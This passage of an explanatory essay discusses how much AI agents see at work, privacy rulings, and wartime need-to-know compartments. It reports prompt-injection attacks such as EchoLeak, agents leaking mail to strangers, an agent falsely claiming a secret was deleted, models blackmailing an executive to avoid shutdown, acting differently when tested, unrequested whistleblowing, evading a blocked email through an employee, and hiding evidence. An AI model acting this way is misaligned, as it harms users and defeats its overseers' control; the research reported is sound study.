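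The case for tool status as the cause is strongest in meetings, where *H* is small. The investors would surely have noticed if a temporary secretary had stayed on the call for hours after Bilzerian left. People can also change their behaviour quickly once they ask whether a note-taker should be there. PYMNTS's *The Meeting Bot Nobody Invited Is Now Exhibit A* (2026), citing *The New York Times*, reports that corporate lawyers have begun removing AI note-takers before meetings start. The article links this to recent lawsuits, so fear of liability may have prompted the lawyers to ask.

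1Password's survey almost allows a useful comparison for accounts and files. It found that 35% of respondents' companies managed agents through their existing access control systems, while 21% had no formal approach. If treating agents as tools leads them to see too much, agents in the first group should reach less unapproved data. Atwell doesn't report whether they did. He argues that companies shouldn't manage agents like human employees, partly because an agent may keep or expose a long-lasting password. Treating an agent like an employee could also give it as much unnecessary access as employees already have.

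In the rerun of the 544 scenarios, the researchers tested more directly whether setting expectations changes what an agent does. In one version, they told each model to use the least powerful function that would work, and labelled every function with its level of privilege. Over-privileged choices by Qwen3.5-397B fell from 38.4% to 2.9%, and the share of tasks it completed without any powerful function rose from 18.8% to 51.1%. Control labels giving each function's response time did not reduce over-privileged choices in any model. But Qwen3.5-397B still used a powerful function in 39.3% of scenarios, which its unchanged permissions allowed.

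## What can go wrong with what an agent has seen?

Reading too much does no damage by itself. Priya's assistant could open the message about her colleague's cancer treatment, book her flights and never use what it read. Harm follows only if the agent passes the information to somebody who shouldn't have it, either by mistake or because an outsider tricked it, or if it uses the information in a way that nobody approved. Narrower access prevents some of these harms, but it does little when the agent needs the damaging information for its task.

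### Passing information on by mistake

Someone might ask an assistant what the weather will be like near their oncologist at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York. The weather service needs only a city and a date, but *ToolMinimize* (Li and Xu, 2026) describes an assistant that sends the hospital's full name and address. The company running the service could then guess that the user has cancer.

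To find out how common this is, they wrote 20 everyday requests containing personal information and marked which details each function needed. They gave every request to three models, once with ordinary instructions and once with instructions to share as little sensitive information as possible.

| Model | Calls with an unnecessary sensitive detail, ordinary instructions | The same, with privacy instructions |
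|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 36.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.5% | 50.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.0% | 76.2% |

Under ordinary instructions, the models withheld most of the unnecessary details they could have shared, passing on between 35% and 41%, but a call counted if it included even one. All three models put a couples counsellor's name in a calendar title and mentioned the user's anxiety and panic attacks in an email asking a manager for a day off. Some of the "unnecessary" labels are debatable, since an accountant may well need the Social Security number that one model sent. The researchers chose requests full of personal information, so the rates would be lower in general use. All three models date from 2024.

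Li and Xu's remedy is a program that sits between the agent and its functions and rewrites each call before it goes out. It can delete a detail, make it less precise, shorten it or replace it with a dummy value. The program scores each call as

$$C = \sum_j s_j \times e \times u_j$$

Here $s_j$ is the sensitivity of detail $j$, from 1 to 4, and $e$ runs from 0.2 for software on the user's own device to 1.0 for an outside company with no data-protection contract. The last term, $u_j$, is 1 if the function doesn't need the detail and 0 if it does. In the weather example, the hospital's name scores 4, and the street address and postcode score 3 each, for a total of 10. Once the program changes the location to "New York, NY", the score is zero.

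In tests on 307 calls by newer versions of the models and by Llama, the program cut this score by 81% to 92%. These figures cover only the details the program detected, and its basic version found fewer than half of direct identifiers such as email addresses and phone numbers. The researchers also ran 20 tasks to completion with simulated services, and 16 gave equivalent results. The other four were map searches that needed an address the program had removed.

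Narrower access to files would have changed nothing in the 20-request experiment, because the users had typed the sensitive details themselves. The assistant also needed the hospital's name to work out the city, but the weather company needed only the city. An organisation therefore has to decide what information each recipient needs, as well as what the agent needs.

*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint test by the Korean and Singaporean governments' AI safety institutes. The researchers gave three agents 12 ordinary office and personal tasks, with no attacker involved, and deliberately left unrelated files within the agents' reach. In one task, the agent had to brief two new employees using their predecessors' files, without passing on sensitive material. No agent handled every task both correctly and safely, and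 agents that finished a task had often opened information they didn't need or sent some to the wrong people.

An agent that fails to send an email can't leak anything in it, so the researchers left such cases out of the safety score and counted them separately. Removing the unrelated files would have prevented some of the unnecessary reading, but it wouldn't have taught an agent which parts of a handover file to leave out.

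### Giving it to whoever asks

Agents can also make the simpler mistake of answering a stranger. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues gave several agents their own email accounts, file storage, long-term memory and access to a chat server. Each agent had an owner. For two weeks in February 2026, twenty AI researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them fail.

One researcher, who didn't own the agent he was talking to, complained about a missing email and said he was short of time. He then asked for a list of recent messages. The agent sent him the senders and subjects of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to him, and later the full text of nine that also had nothing to do with him. In another case, an agent refused a direct request for the Social Security number in an email. When the researcher asked for the whole email instead, the agent sent it unredacted, including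 the Social Security number, a bank account number and medical details.

These agents managed their mailboxes, so removing their access would have prevented the leak but also stopped them from doing their job. They lacked a dependable rule about who could ask for the contents. Keeping fewer messages would also have helped, provided that deletion worked. In a third case, a researcher asked an agent to delete an email containing a fictional password. The agent had no function for deleting mail, so it wiped the email setup on its own machine and reported that the secret was gone. Its owner found the message still on the mail provider's server.

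The experiment shows that such failures are possible, but the researchers didn't try to estimate how often they happen. They also ignored the software's security recommendations, which warn against letting untrusted people talk to an agent directly. An organisation that followed this advice would have avoided many of these conversations.

### When an outsider steers the agent

Telling an agent not to share sensitive information with someone may not stop it from doing so. The mathematician Hannah Fry and her collaborators gave an agent email, social media accounts and a payment card. They introduced it to a newcomer called George, who was Fry using another phone, and told it to share nothing sensitive with him. According to Human Resources Director's *An AI agent gave out confidential information to save itself* (2026), George claimed that the agent's memory was about to be wiped and that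 only full disclosure could restore it. The agent gave him its usernames, passwords and access keys, then posted them on a public website.

Brendan Maginnis, who built the agent with Fry, blamed its combination of access to private data, access to the internet and exposure to instructions from people it shouldn't trust. An attacker can exploit that combination without talking to the agent, through *prompt injection*, which means planting instructions in something the agent will read so that it follows them. This can work because the user's request and the fetched documents share the context window, and the model can't reliably separate the user's instructions from the planted ones.

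The best-documented workplace example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot could read the emails and files its user could open (Reddy and Gujral, *EchoLeak*, 2025). An attacker with no account at the company could send an employee an email containing hidden instructions. The employee didn't have to click on anything. If they later asked Copilot about an internal matter, its search could fetch the attacker's email along with confidential documents. Copilot would then include sensitive details in its answer in a form that sent them to the attacker. Microsoft had several safeguards against this, but the security researchers who found the flaw got past all of them.

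Copilot's broad access contributed to the attack in two ways. First, Copilot searched both emails from strangers and private company files to answer the same question, which put the attacker's instructions and the company's secrets in one context window. Second, its inherited permissions gave the attacker more data to target.

The security firm Aim Security discovered the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it in May, before the details became public in June, and found no evidence that anyone had used it against a customer. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. The paper also describes a similar flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when a user had connected it to Gmail. There the data left from the AI provider's servers,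 so an employer watching its own computers might have seen nothing unusual.

If Copilot had been able to open only one project's folder, an attacker could have taken only that project's secrets. But an employee asking about the project would have needed some of those documents, and the attacker could still have taken them. So narrower access reduces how much an attacker gets but doesn't prevent the attack. Excluding outsiders' emails when Copilot searched internal files would have prevented it, though Copilot would then have missed anything relevant that a customer or supplier had written.

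Known attacks of this kind now work less often. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) replayed reported incidents in simulations with five recent models, and 11 of the 12 prompt-injection incidents did not recur. The models still caused harm in 18% to 33% of all incident sessions, compared with at most 1% of matched sessions without the trigger. These figures cover many kinds of damage, including deleted files, so they aren't leak rates.

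The result for prompt injection is encouraging, but replaying old attacks doesn't test new ones. The experiment was also too small to rule out success rates below somewhere between 11% and 20%, depending on the incident. Even a low rate is useful to an attacker who can send the same email to many people. If an attack works one time in ten and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is

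$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 0.88$$

### Using what it has read against people

The studies of human insiders could not show whether a model might develop something like a motive. In 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, tested a related question by giving 16 models from several developers access to the email of a fictional company. A model could learn from the emails that the company was about to shut it down and that the executive responsible was having an affair. According to VentureBeat, Claude wrote to the executive and threatened to tell his wife and the board about the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

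Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs, as Nolan (2025), in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*, reports. The rate was 80% for GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1. The researchers then varied the conditions:

- When they told the model not to endanger people or use personal affairs as leverage, blackmail fell from 96% to 37%.
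- When they said the replacement would pursue the same goals, models still blackmailed the executive.
- When the company's new direction conflicted with a model's assigned goals, all 16 models leaked confidential documents in at least some runs, even if nobody had threatened to shut them down.

An obvious objection is that the researchers designed the scenario to produce this result. They put the ideal leverage in the model's inbox and left it little choice except to accept its replacement or do something harmful. Anthropic acknowledged that it "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm", and its researchers had not seen such behaviour in real use. The 96% figure is therefore not an estimate of how often office agents behave this way.

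The experiment still has some value despite this objection, because real mailboxes do contain affairs and a model might behave worse outside a test. Claude blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it thought it was being tested. This comparison is only suggestive, since the runs may have differed in other ways.

Here, unlike in the weather example, showing the agent less would have removed its means of doing harm. Few office tasks require an agent to know about an executive's affair, and an agent that hasn't read about it can't threaten to reveal it. The researchers recommended need-to-know limits like those for human employees. Such limits would do less to stop document leaks, because an agent working for a defence contractor may need the blueprints it could leak. An agent reading office mail may also come across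 information about its own supervision, such as the shutdown notice.

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, published in May 2026, reports that no Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this test. The company traced the earlier blackmail mainly to its safety training, which had consisted largely of chat conversations and had not covered agents that use software.

A model may score zero because it has learned to pass one particular test. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), the longer technical account, reports that training on scenarios resembling the test lowered the blackmail rate but didn't improve results on a broader set of checks. Training on conversations in which the model advised a person facing an ethical dilemma worked better on both measures. Only two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, had any training on the lookalike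 scenarios, so the later models' scores are more convincing, although their training data may have included accounts of the famous experiment.

There is also direct evidence that one of the zeros depended partly on the model recognising a test. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that when researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal signals that it was in a test, its blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7%, which is still far below 96%.

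Lynch and colleagues also searched for new failures in simulated workplaces, including some where the user had bad intentions. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro found a confidential HR file and helped its user blackmail a fellow board member over a vote. The agent could do this without a motive of its own, because the user wanted leverage and the agent had access to a file that provided it. Denying the agent access to HR files would have prevented this particular harm, whatever the model's character.

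### Reporting wrongdoing

An agent that finds evidence of a crime in the files might report it. Many people would welcome that if the evidence was sound and lives were at risk. Fewer would welcome it if the agent had misread a spreadsheet, or if it reported an employee for looking for another job.

Early tests mainly covered serious wrongdoing. SnitchBench, which the programmer Simon Willison ran in May 2025, uses only four scenarios to check whether a model that sees evidence of severe harm tries to contact government agencies or the media. In *AI Snitches Get Glitches*, Jeong, Pham and colleagues (2026) built a larger test with 303 reportable situations, ranging from dangerous products to private matters such as political activity. They asked an agent to summarise a folder of documents and let it send email. They didn't tell it to report anything, but they did tell it to act according to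 its values.

Six of the ten models reported somebody at least occasionally. The paper's abstract gives rates of "at least 3–30%" for several models, while its detailed results put GLM 5.1 above 35% and Gemini 3.1 Pro above 90%. The rates depend partly on what counts as reporting, and the researchers included writing an unrequested file as well as sending an email. Models were most likely to report public dangers, but GLM 5.1 and the Gemini models also reported some private matters. In several cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro inferred from its instructions that the company was monitoring its staff and reported the employer instead.

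An employer can also make an agent inform on people. With rewritten instructions, almost every model tested reported users in more than 75% of cases. In a demonstration with Claude Cowork, Anthropic's office agent, a fictional PhD student asked for a to-do list. The student's adviser had given the agent hidden instructions to forward its findings, and it told the adviser about a job offer it had found in the student's files.

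*Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026) points out that an agent can report only what it knows, and that it answers to both the company that made it and the person using it. Limiting what it knows would protect the student, whose offer letter had little to do with the adviser's projects. The same limit could hide a defective product. In one of Jeong and colleagues' scenarios, home batteries catch fire, and the evidence is spread over an email thread, a memo and a log. An agent that saw only one of those files might miss the danger, which would help the company keep it secret while its customers remained at risk.

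The newer simulations by Lynch and colleagues show how hard it is to separate reporting suspected wrongdoing from ordinary work. A fictional founder who was closing his startup asked GPT-5.5 to tell investors how much money they would get back. The company's files showed a $35,000 transfer to the founder's personal account. In one run, the agent helped him disguise it. In another, it told the lawyer handling the closure what it had found, then warned the investors after the founder had ordered it to stop. The agent needed only the investor list and an email template to send the first notice, but it had to see the transfer once the founder asked it to edit the list of assets.

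In another scenario, an agent at an AI company believed that the company had published a misleading safety result. Thirteen models were each run 20 times, and in nine of the 260 runs the agent itself sent confidential information outside the company or tried to. That count excludes cases where the agent worked through a person. In one such case, Claude Opus 4.5 tried to email outside auditors, and the system blocked the message. It then gave the evidence to a frightened junior employee, described ways she could get it out, and drafted a question for her to post where researchers from other companies would see it. Blocking the agent's email was not enough to contain the information, because the agent could still share it with someone whose messages nobody blocked.

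Other agents err in the opposite direction, by hiding wrongdoing. In *I must delete the evidence*, Rivasseau and Fung (2026) tested 16 models in an invented company where evidence of fraud and violence threatened profits, and most of the models suppressed it. So when an organisation gives an agent wide access to its files, neither the organisation nor its customers can be sure whether the agent will keep a secret or report a crime.

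## Should an AI agent count as a tool or as a party?

Unlike a photocopier, an AI agent might keep a company's secret or report it to a lawyer. But nobody can hold the agent to a confidentiality agreement or dismiss it for breaking one. People who agree that agents see too much can therefore still disagree about how to classify them. Some would keep treating agents as tools and fix their permissions, while others would treat each agent as a party. A middle position sets access by what the software can do, without deciding whether it is a tool or a party. Judges and security staff have already had to decide related questions, and their answers differ.

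### The case for a tool

When something goes wrong, a person has to answer for it. After Teixeira's leaks, the Air National Guard could discipline fifteen people, but an agent has no rank or salary to lose. If the official account of a leak ends with "the agent decided to send it", the manager who connected the agent to the files and the company that sold the agent may both escape blame. Calling the agent a tool keeps attention on the people who chose it and set it up.

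Calling software a participant can also invite misplaced trust. In the small experiment with two identical chatbots, people wrote more to the one researchers had introduced as a human called Sam. A company that gives its agent a first name and a place on the staff list may encourage employees to confide in it.

Cosgrove (2026) argues in the opinion piece *AI agents don't create new risk. They inherit it* that agents amplify existing risks through inherited access. A good deal of the evidence fits this argument, including the hospital's outdated invitation list. On this view, the solution is to fix permissions that were already wrong. If a company stops sharing its salary spreadsheet with everyone, it protects the spreadsheet from nosy employees as well as from agents.

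The argument is weakest for meetings. When the investors kept talking after Alex Bilzerian left the call, there was no misconfigured folder to repair. Also, permissions that are safe for a person may be unsafe for software, because Priya will never reread most of her 12,000 messages and files, but an agent can search them all.

### The case for a party

An AI agent might work out from three individually harmless documents that a company is planning a takeover. The bugged typewriters in Moscow passed on every keystroke but couldn't make that kind of inference. People are careful around other people because people understand what they hear, remember it and may act on it. If an agent can do the same, it should have its own identity, its own record and a separate decision about what it may access.

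Suppose Priya's assistant signs in with her password. The file server's log will show that Priya opened the message about her colleague's cancer treatment, and her employer can't tell from the log whether she or the assistant read it. If the assistant has its own account, what it opens is logged under that account. Somebody also has to decide which of the 12,000 items the assistant may open. They can close its account after the trip without locking Priya out.

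This addresses part of the worry about responsibility. The organisation can name both the agent and an employee who answers for it on the account without anyone having to think of the agent as a colleague, much as a company car has a number plate and a registered keeper.

But a decision about access can still be a bad one. West German officials vetted the secretaries in Bonn, and some of the secretaries still spied. A manager who has to approve hundreds of agents might give them as much unneeded access as new employees often get.

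### Access by capacity and reach

Under the middle position, an organisation sets aside the argument about status and considers what the software can do with the information it receives and how much information it can get. A spell-checker that runs on a laptop and keeps nothing may process every word of a confidential letter, yet it needs little supervision. A note-taker that stores transcripts on a supplier's servers and emails them to everyone invited needs more. An agent that reads strangers' emails, opens company files and sends messages needs the tightest limits, because an attacker can exploit that combination.

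An organisation could apply this rule now without settling what an agent is, but measuring capacity is difficult. A supplier can add a memory or a new function in an update, so an agent's capacity may change after someone has approved its access. The supplier may also be technically able to use information that it has promised not to use, a problem that judges in California have been arguing about for years.

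### A recorder or an eavesdropper?

Section 631 of the California Invasion of Privacy Act applies to anyone who reads, or tries to learn, the contents of a communication in transit without the consent of everyone taking part. It doesn't apply to someone recording their own conversation, although another section of the Act restricts the recording of confidential conversations, even by participants.

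Two old telephone cases distinguish a party to a conversation from an eavesdropper. In *Rogers v. Ulrich* (1975), a man taped his own call, and the court held that this wasn't eavesdropping because he was part of the conversation. In *Ribas v. Clark* (1985), a woman asked a friend to listen on an extension while she talked to her former husband. The California Supreme Court treated the friend as an eavesdropper, an "unannounced second auditor", even though one of the speakers had invited her.

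In January 2023, Judge Charles Breyer of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California had to decide in *Javier v. Assurance IQ, LLC* which case modern software resembles. Florentino Javier had filled in an online form for a life insurance quote. Software from another company, ActiveProspect, recorded his keystrokes and mouse clicks for the insurance site.

Earlier judges had split, with some holding that a supplier working only for its customer was an extension of that customer, like Ulrich's tape recorder. Breyer disagreed for two reasons. The section separately penalises using intercepted information, so it made little sense to require proof of use before calling someone an eavesdropper. And the court in *Ribas* had not cared what the friend meant to do with what she heard. He asked instead whether the supplier was *capable* of using the recording for its own purposes,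 and found that Javier had plausibly alleged it was.

Breyer left suppliers a second possible defence. A service might become so common that people would in effect be speaking to it directly. If that reasoning were applied to note-takers, the objection to their presence would weaken as companies used them more often. Javier's claim failed at this stage because he had sued too late, but Breyer allowed him to amend his complaint.

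The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California applied the capability test to AI in *Ambriz v. Google, LLC*. Google's software for call centres answers customers with a "virtual agent", transcribes their calls and suggests replies to human staff. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first complaint in June 2024, finding that Google was acting for Verizon and that the law exempts telephone companies and those who act for them.

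The callers amended their complaint. Goodwin (2025), a law firm, reports that Google compared its product to a tape recorder and argued that software is not a "person". In February 2025 the judge applied the capability test and let the claim proceed. ZwillGen, another law firm, reports that Google raised four defences against the section 631 claim and that all of them failed. The ruling did not decide whether Google had broken the law.

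Breyer considered ActiveProspect's software again in April 2025, this time with evidence. A few of the company's employees could log in to customers' accounts to fix problems. The company's contract barred it from using the data for its own ends, but Breyer (2025) held in *Torres v. Prudential Financial, Inc* that a policy doesn't change what a company is able to do. That left a real dispute about whether ActiveProspect was an outsider.

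The defendants still won, because section 631 requires someone to read a message, or try to, while it is in transit, and the software had only stored keystrokes mechanically and reassembled them later. In September 2025 the companies were asking the appeal court to uphold the judgment, according to MLex's *ActiveProspect, Prudential ask US court to affirm judgment against privacy case* (2025).

Other courts have also refused to treat being able to read data as having read it. A 2025 appeal over a chat service on Converse's website failed partly because nobody had shown that the supplier read the messages, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips. In July 2026, a federal court rejected a complaint about Google's Gemini assistant in Gmail, Chat and Meet. Wen, a lawyer, explains that the users had described what Gemini could have accessed but not anything it did access, so they had not shown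 a concrete injury. They could also switch the feature off.

Under these rulings, a supplier's capability may be enough to make it an outsider, but customers need to allege or prove more to win. That may be easier to do with AI note-takers. Breyer stressed that ActiveProspect didn't analyse or summarise what people typed, whereas summarising a meeting while people are talking does seem to be an attempt to learn what they mean. A note-taker that works only from a stored recording might fall outside section 631, even if it produced the same summary an hour later.

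The plaintiffs in the Otter.ai litigation allege actual use, so their case doesn't depend on capability alone. The court decided only that they could go on arguing that Otter.ai is an eavesdropper, as Baird Holm explains, although Clifford Chance writes that the court held it to be one. Judge Eumi Lee let the main federal and California wiretapping claims proceed, along with a claim under Illinois's biometric privacy law. She also gave the plaintiffs permission to amend their complaint, according to MLex's *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (2026).

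Two suits filed in July 2026 extend the dispute. Saladrigas, Farley and Lewis (2026), in *The Wave Continues to Build*, report that the plaintiff suing Granola never used its software or agreed to its terms. She says someone else's copy recorded her. Her complaint quotes a line from Granola's website, "Other people in the room won't know it's there." The other suit is against SoundHound, whose software allegedly answers restaurants' phones before any person does.

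Courts have not settled on one approach. Holland & Knight (2026) report that another court adopted the capability test in a case against Invoca, a company whose software analyses calls. In January 2026 an Illinois court dismissed a federal wiretapping claim against the call platform RingCentral and the dental company that used it. These cases matter to an employer even if nobody sues its supplier. Bloomberg Government's *AI Notetaking Poses Wiretapping, Discovery, and Ethical Pitfalls* warns that a supplier with rights to mine the data can make its customer liable too.

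These cases help only a little with the status of agents, because the alleged eavesdropper is always a company. Breyer accepted that Javier would have had no claim if the insurance site had written the recording software itself. Under section 631, he wrote, "it has always mattered who is holding the tape recorder". A firm that builds an agent and runs it on its own servers might avoid this dispute, even if the agent reads as much as an outside vendor's would and passes it to the wrong employee.

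### Telling an AI service a secret

Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer about legal advice. In 2025, Bradley Heppner, a company executive, learned that he was the target of a fraud investigation. He used Claude, without his lawyers' direction, to prepare reports on his possible defence. The FBI arrested him that November and seized about 31 documents recording his exchanges with Claude. He pleaded not guilty, and his lawyers argued that privilege covered the documents.

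In *United States v. Heppner*, Rakoff (2026) rejected the claim that Heppner's chats with Claude were protected by attorney-client privilege, because Claude is not a lawyer. The chats weren't confidential either, because Anthropic told users in its privacy policy at the time that it collected their conversations, used them for training and might disclose them to others, including regulators. Heppner had also consulted Claude on his own initiative.

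Some commentators had compared using an AI system to using an online word processor. Judge Rakoff replied that this only weakened the claim to privilege, which depends on "a trusting human relationship", quoting an article on the subject. Yet he also treated Claude and its maker as outsiders. If Heppner had typed in information from his lawyers, he gave up the privilege "just as if he had shared it with any other third party".

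The result might have been different if Heppner's lawyers had told him to use Claude. Rakoff suggested that Claude could then have resembled a trained professional working as the lawyer's agent. Bloomberg Law's *Groundbreaking AI Privilege Opinion Offers Roadmap for Counsel* (2026) finds these remarks more interesting than the decision, but they were not needed to decide the case, so they are not binding.

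Some early commentary went further than the ruling. Venable's *AI, Privilege, and the Heppner Ruling* (2026) disputes the idea that any use of AI automatically waives privilege, and notes that Rakoff applied ordinary rules. AI Law Wiki's *United States v Heppner* suggests that courts may treat business versions with confidentiality promises differently. It pairs the case with *Warner v. Gilbarco*, in which the court protected material prepared for a lawsuit with AI's help. Rakoff's opinion doesn't bind other trial judges, and he declined to follow an earlier decision from his own district about material prepared without a lawyer's direction.

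Rakoff's reasoning fits the middle position fairly well. He looked at the terms of service and at who had directed the work, and neither depends on what Claude is. For a company, the practical danger is that an employee connects a personal AI account to a mailbox full of legal advice.

### Is an agent an insider?

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) defines an insider as "any person who has or had authorized access" to an organisation's resources, or knowledge of them. Read literally, this definition excludes an AI agent, even one that can open every file its user can. It still covers the user and the administrator who connected the agent, which suits those who want responsibility to stay with people. But a security team that looked only for suspicious people could miss an agent following a stranger's instructions.

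Many companies have already widened their definition of insider risk. *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on a survey by Trellix, which sells security products, of 600 chief information security officers at firms with more than 1,000 employees. Of these officers, 78% included AI agents and machine identities in the definition.

At 95% of the companies surveyed, or about 570, an agent or other autonomous system had some link to an insider incident in the previous year. Only 587 companies reported any insider incident, so respondents probably counted very loose connections. The 95% figure also doesn't measure how serious the incidents were. Among the 587, careless people accounted for 43% of incidents on average, deliberate misuse by people for 29%, and AI or autonomous systems for 28%.

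The survey also casts some doubt on the claim that treating agents as tools keeps responsibility clear. Pogorelec points out that an agent using someone else's credentials can make decisions that no person individually approved, which leaves it unclear who is responsible for the result. That responsibility may fall on whoever runs security. Ninety-two percent of the security chiefs said they had become more accountable for insider incidents, and 69% worried about personal liability.

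Trellix's security chief, David Soto, wants companies to govern agents "like the privileged identities they are". Standards bodies are moving in a similar direction. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper for a project on identifying AI agents, authorising what they do and tracking their actions. The paper was a proposal for discussion and imposed no duty on companies.

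Counting agents as insiders takes little effort if a company changes nothing else. The published results don't compare the 78% of companies that count agents as insiders with the rest, so they can't show whether those companies gave agents narrower access or had fewer serious incidents.

### Where the views really part

All three positions allow narrower access and a separate account with a responsible human owner. They disagree about whether repairing old permissions is enough, whether every agent needs its own decision, and whether naming the agent weakens human responsibility.

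A company could test the first two points by giving the same agent the same 200 office tasks under three arrangements. In the first, the agent would use employees' accounts after the company had removed access those employees didn't need. In the second, it would have its own account, and a manager would approve its access for each type of task. In the third, a fixed rule would set its access according to what it can read, store and send. Researchers would count the items the agent could reach but didn't need for the task, how many of those it read, the tasks it failed for lack of information, and the hours staff spent on permissions.

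If the repaired accounts did as well as the separate ones, the tool view would be right about access. If separate decisions removed much more excess access without causing more failures, that would favour the party view. The middle position would be the best choice if the fixed rule removed as much excess with less work. A test on files wouldn't cover meetings. For those, the company would need to check whether people remove a note-taker more often once the host has to admit it by name.

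To test responsibility, researchers could instead give managers the same report of a leak, varying only whether it describes the agent as software that an employee configured or as a participant with its own account. They could then ask who should answer for the leak and what should change. If managers who read the second version blamed the agent and left its settings alone, the tool view's warning would deserve a lot of weight. A third version, naming the responsible employee beside the agent, would show whether that addition solves the problem.

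Within the middle position, there is still a dispute over whether a supplier's promise should count when judging what its software can do. Breyer gave such promises no weight when deciding whether ActiveProspect was an outsider, while Rakoff relied on Anthropic's privacy policy when deciding that Heppner's chats weren't confidential. A higher court could settle the legal question for section 631, but a company choosing an agent would still need evidence about how often suppliers keep their promises. Outside audits of what suppliers store would be one way to get it.

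## How have need-to-know rules worked, and what have they cost?

An organisation can't narrow its AI agents' access without deciding what each one needs, whatever it calls them. Armies and intelligence services have long made that decision about people, often by using a *compartment*, a named body of information with its own list of those admitted. A working compartment also has a reason for each name on the list, briefings for people who join and leave, and a record of who holds what. At the leaving briefing, people hand back their papers and access, and are told that they must still keep the secret. Ernest Oldham could still get into the Foreign Office building after he was dismissed, so the Foreign Office can't have done this properly with him.

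### The BIGOT list

In September 1943 the staff planning the invasion of France began marking some papers BIGOT. According to the Eisenhower Foundation's *Secrecy* (2025), these papers disclosed the target area or the precise dates, and only a small group of officers could see them.

Officers got onto the list because of their work. In *The BIGOT List*, Farmer writes that her husband, Kyrle, was the most junior officer on the list for 83 Group, an air force formation. He was responsible for maps and plans, and he could hardly have prepared them without knowing where the landings would be.

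High rank alone did not give a person access. George Elsey, an American naval officer, recalled in his memoirs that a junior officer kept King George VI out of the intelligence centre on an American ship because "nobody told me he was a Bigot". The king probably knew the plan already. ibiblio's *The Operation Begins*, a chapter of a US Navy history, records that he attended a presentation of it on 15 May 1944, ten days before he visited the American ships at Portland. If he did know the plan, the officer followed the rule, but nobody had given him an up-to-date list.

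The planners also kept track of the papers. Old Nautibits, a collector's site, describes a set of BIGOT documents that all carried the same copy number, 72. According to Laurenceau's *Operation Bigot*, ten officers carrying BIGOT papers went missing when German boats attacked a landing rehearsal in April 1944. Without a record, the Allies could not have known how many people to look for. They later found the officers' bodies.

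Most of the invasion force eventually had to learn the plan, so the Allies released it in stages. On 24 April the naval commander, Admiral Bertram Ramsay, issued about 700 pages of orders in sealed envelopes. Senior commanders who needed the information immediately could open theirs, but everyone else had to wait until late on 25 May. By then the Allies had stopped private letters and telephone calls and confined the men to their ships. Officers briefed the men only after that, so large numbers of people learned the secret only when they had little chance to pass it on. The crews of 54 old ships that the Allies would sink as breakwaters left Scotland on 31 May. They thought they were going only to anchorages further south, which was all they needed to know for the first leg of the voyage.

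Excluding people can reveal information, as Cornelia Kapp found in Ankara when Moyzisch sent her out of the room. The Normandy planners worried that people would notice if about 80 war reporters all disappeared from their usual haunts just before the landings. On 22 May they sent the reporters to their ships for about 24 hours and then let them go, so that people would read less into a second disappearance.

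There were still leaks. Some people on the list talked to the "un-bigotted", the Navy history's term for those who were not on it. On 31 May tug captains prematurely received charts of the Bay of the Seine, where the landings would take place. The planners then also gave them top-secret charts of the Boulogne area to disguise the landing site. A list also can't protect a paper that a recipient takes home. Bazna had photographed a paper marked BIGOT in the British ambassador's residence.

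The landings did surprise the Germans, but the list doesn't fully explain why. The Navy history also cites Allied deception, the weakness of German forces by that stage, and Allied aircraft that kept German reconnaissance away.

Secrecy made the operation harder to run. Sealed orders go out of date, and Ramsay's staff feared that thousands of recipients would open a thick book on the eve of the invasion and have to make many corrections before they could use it. He froze all plans on 12 May to prevent this. It helped that he had been circulating drafts to his commanders since November and asking for objections, so nothing in the final orders surprised them.

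Secrecy also affected the public. A list could limit who read the papers, but anyone on the south coast could see the ships. Eisenhower, the supreme commander, asked the government to close coastal areas to civilians, and Churchill objected to the burden on them. Liberation Trilogy's *I Could Cheerfully Shoot the Offender* reports that a committee answered Churchill with a one-page list of secret equipment that visitors would probably expose, including artificial harbours and floating tanks. The ban went ahead in April.

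### Inside the fence at Los Alamos

The Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, restricted information mainly by place. The Army wanted to keep everything about the bomb's design at the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico. Richard Feynman, who worked there as a young physicist, recalls in *Los Alamos From Below* that senior staff at Oak Ridge, the plant that separated the uranium, knew what they were separating but not how the bomb worked. The workers under them didn't know what they were doing at all. At Los Alamos, however, physicists talked freely. When Feynman arrived, a colleague was explaining the whole problem to newcomers at a blackboard.

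Klaus Fuchs, one of the physicists at Los Alamos, was a spy. Feynman borrowed Fuchs's car when Feynman's wife was dying, and learned only later that Fuchs had used it to carry secrets to Santa Fe. Like the secretaries in Bonn, Fuchs needed much of what he knew for his work. Compartments reduce the number of people who can betray a secret, but they don't stop a traitor who is authorised to know it.

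Compartments also fail when they are too inconvenient to use. After the war, armed guards watched a vault that held the laboratory's documents. Frederic de Hoffmann, who was deciding which of them to declassify, got tired of walking there and had copies of them all put in nine filing cabinets in his offices, which made the guards almost irrelevant. Feynman recounts that he opened all nine cabinets by guessing their combination, 27-18-28, from the mathematical constant *e*.

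### Rules that a computer can enforce

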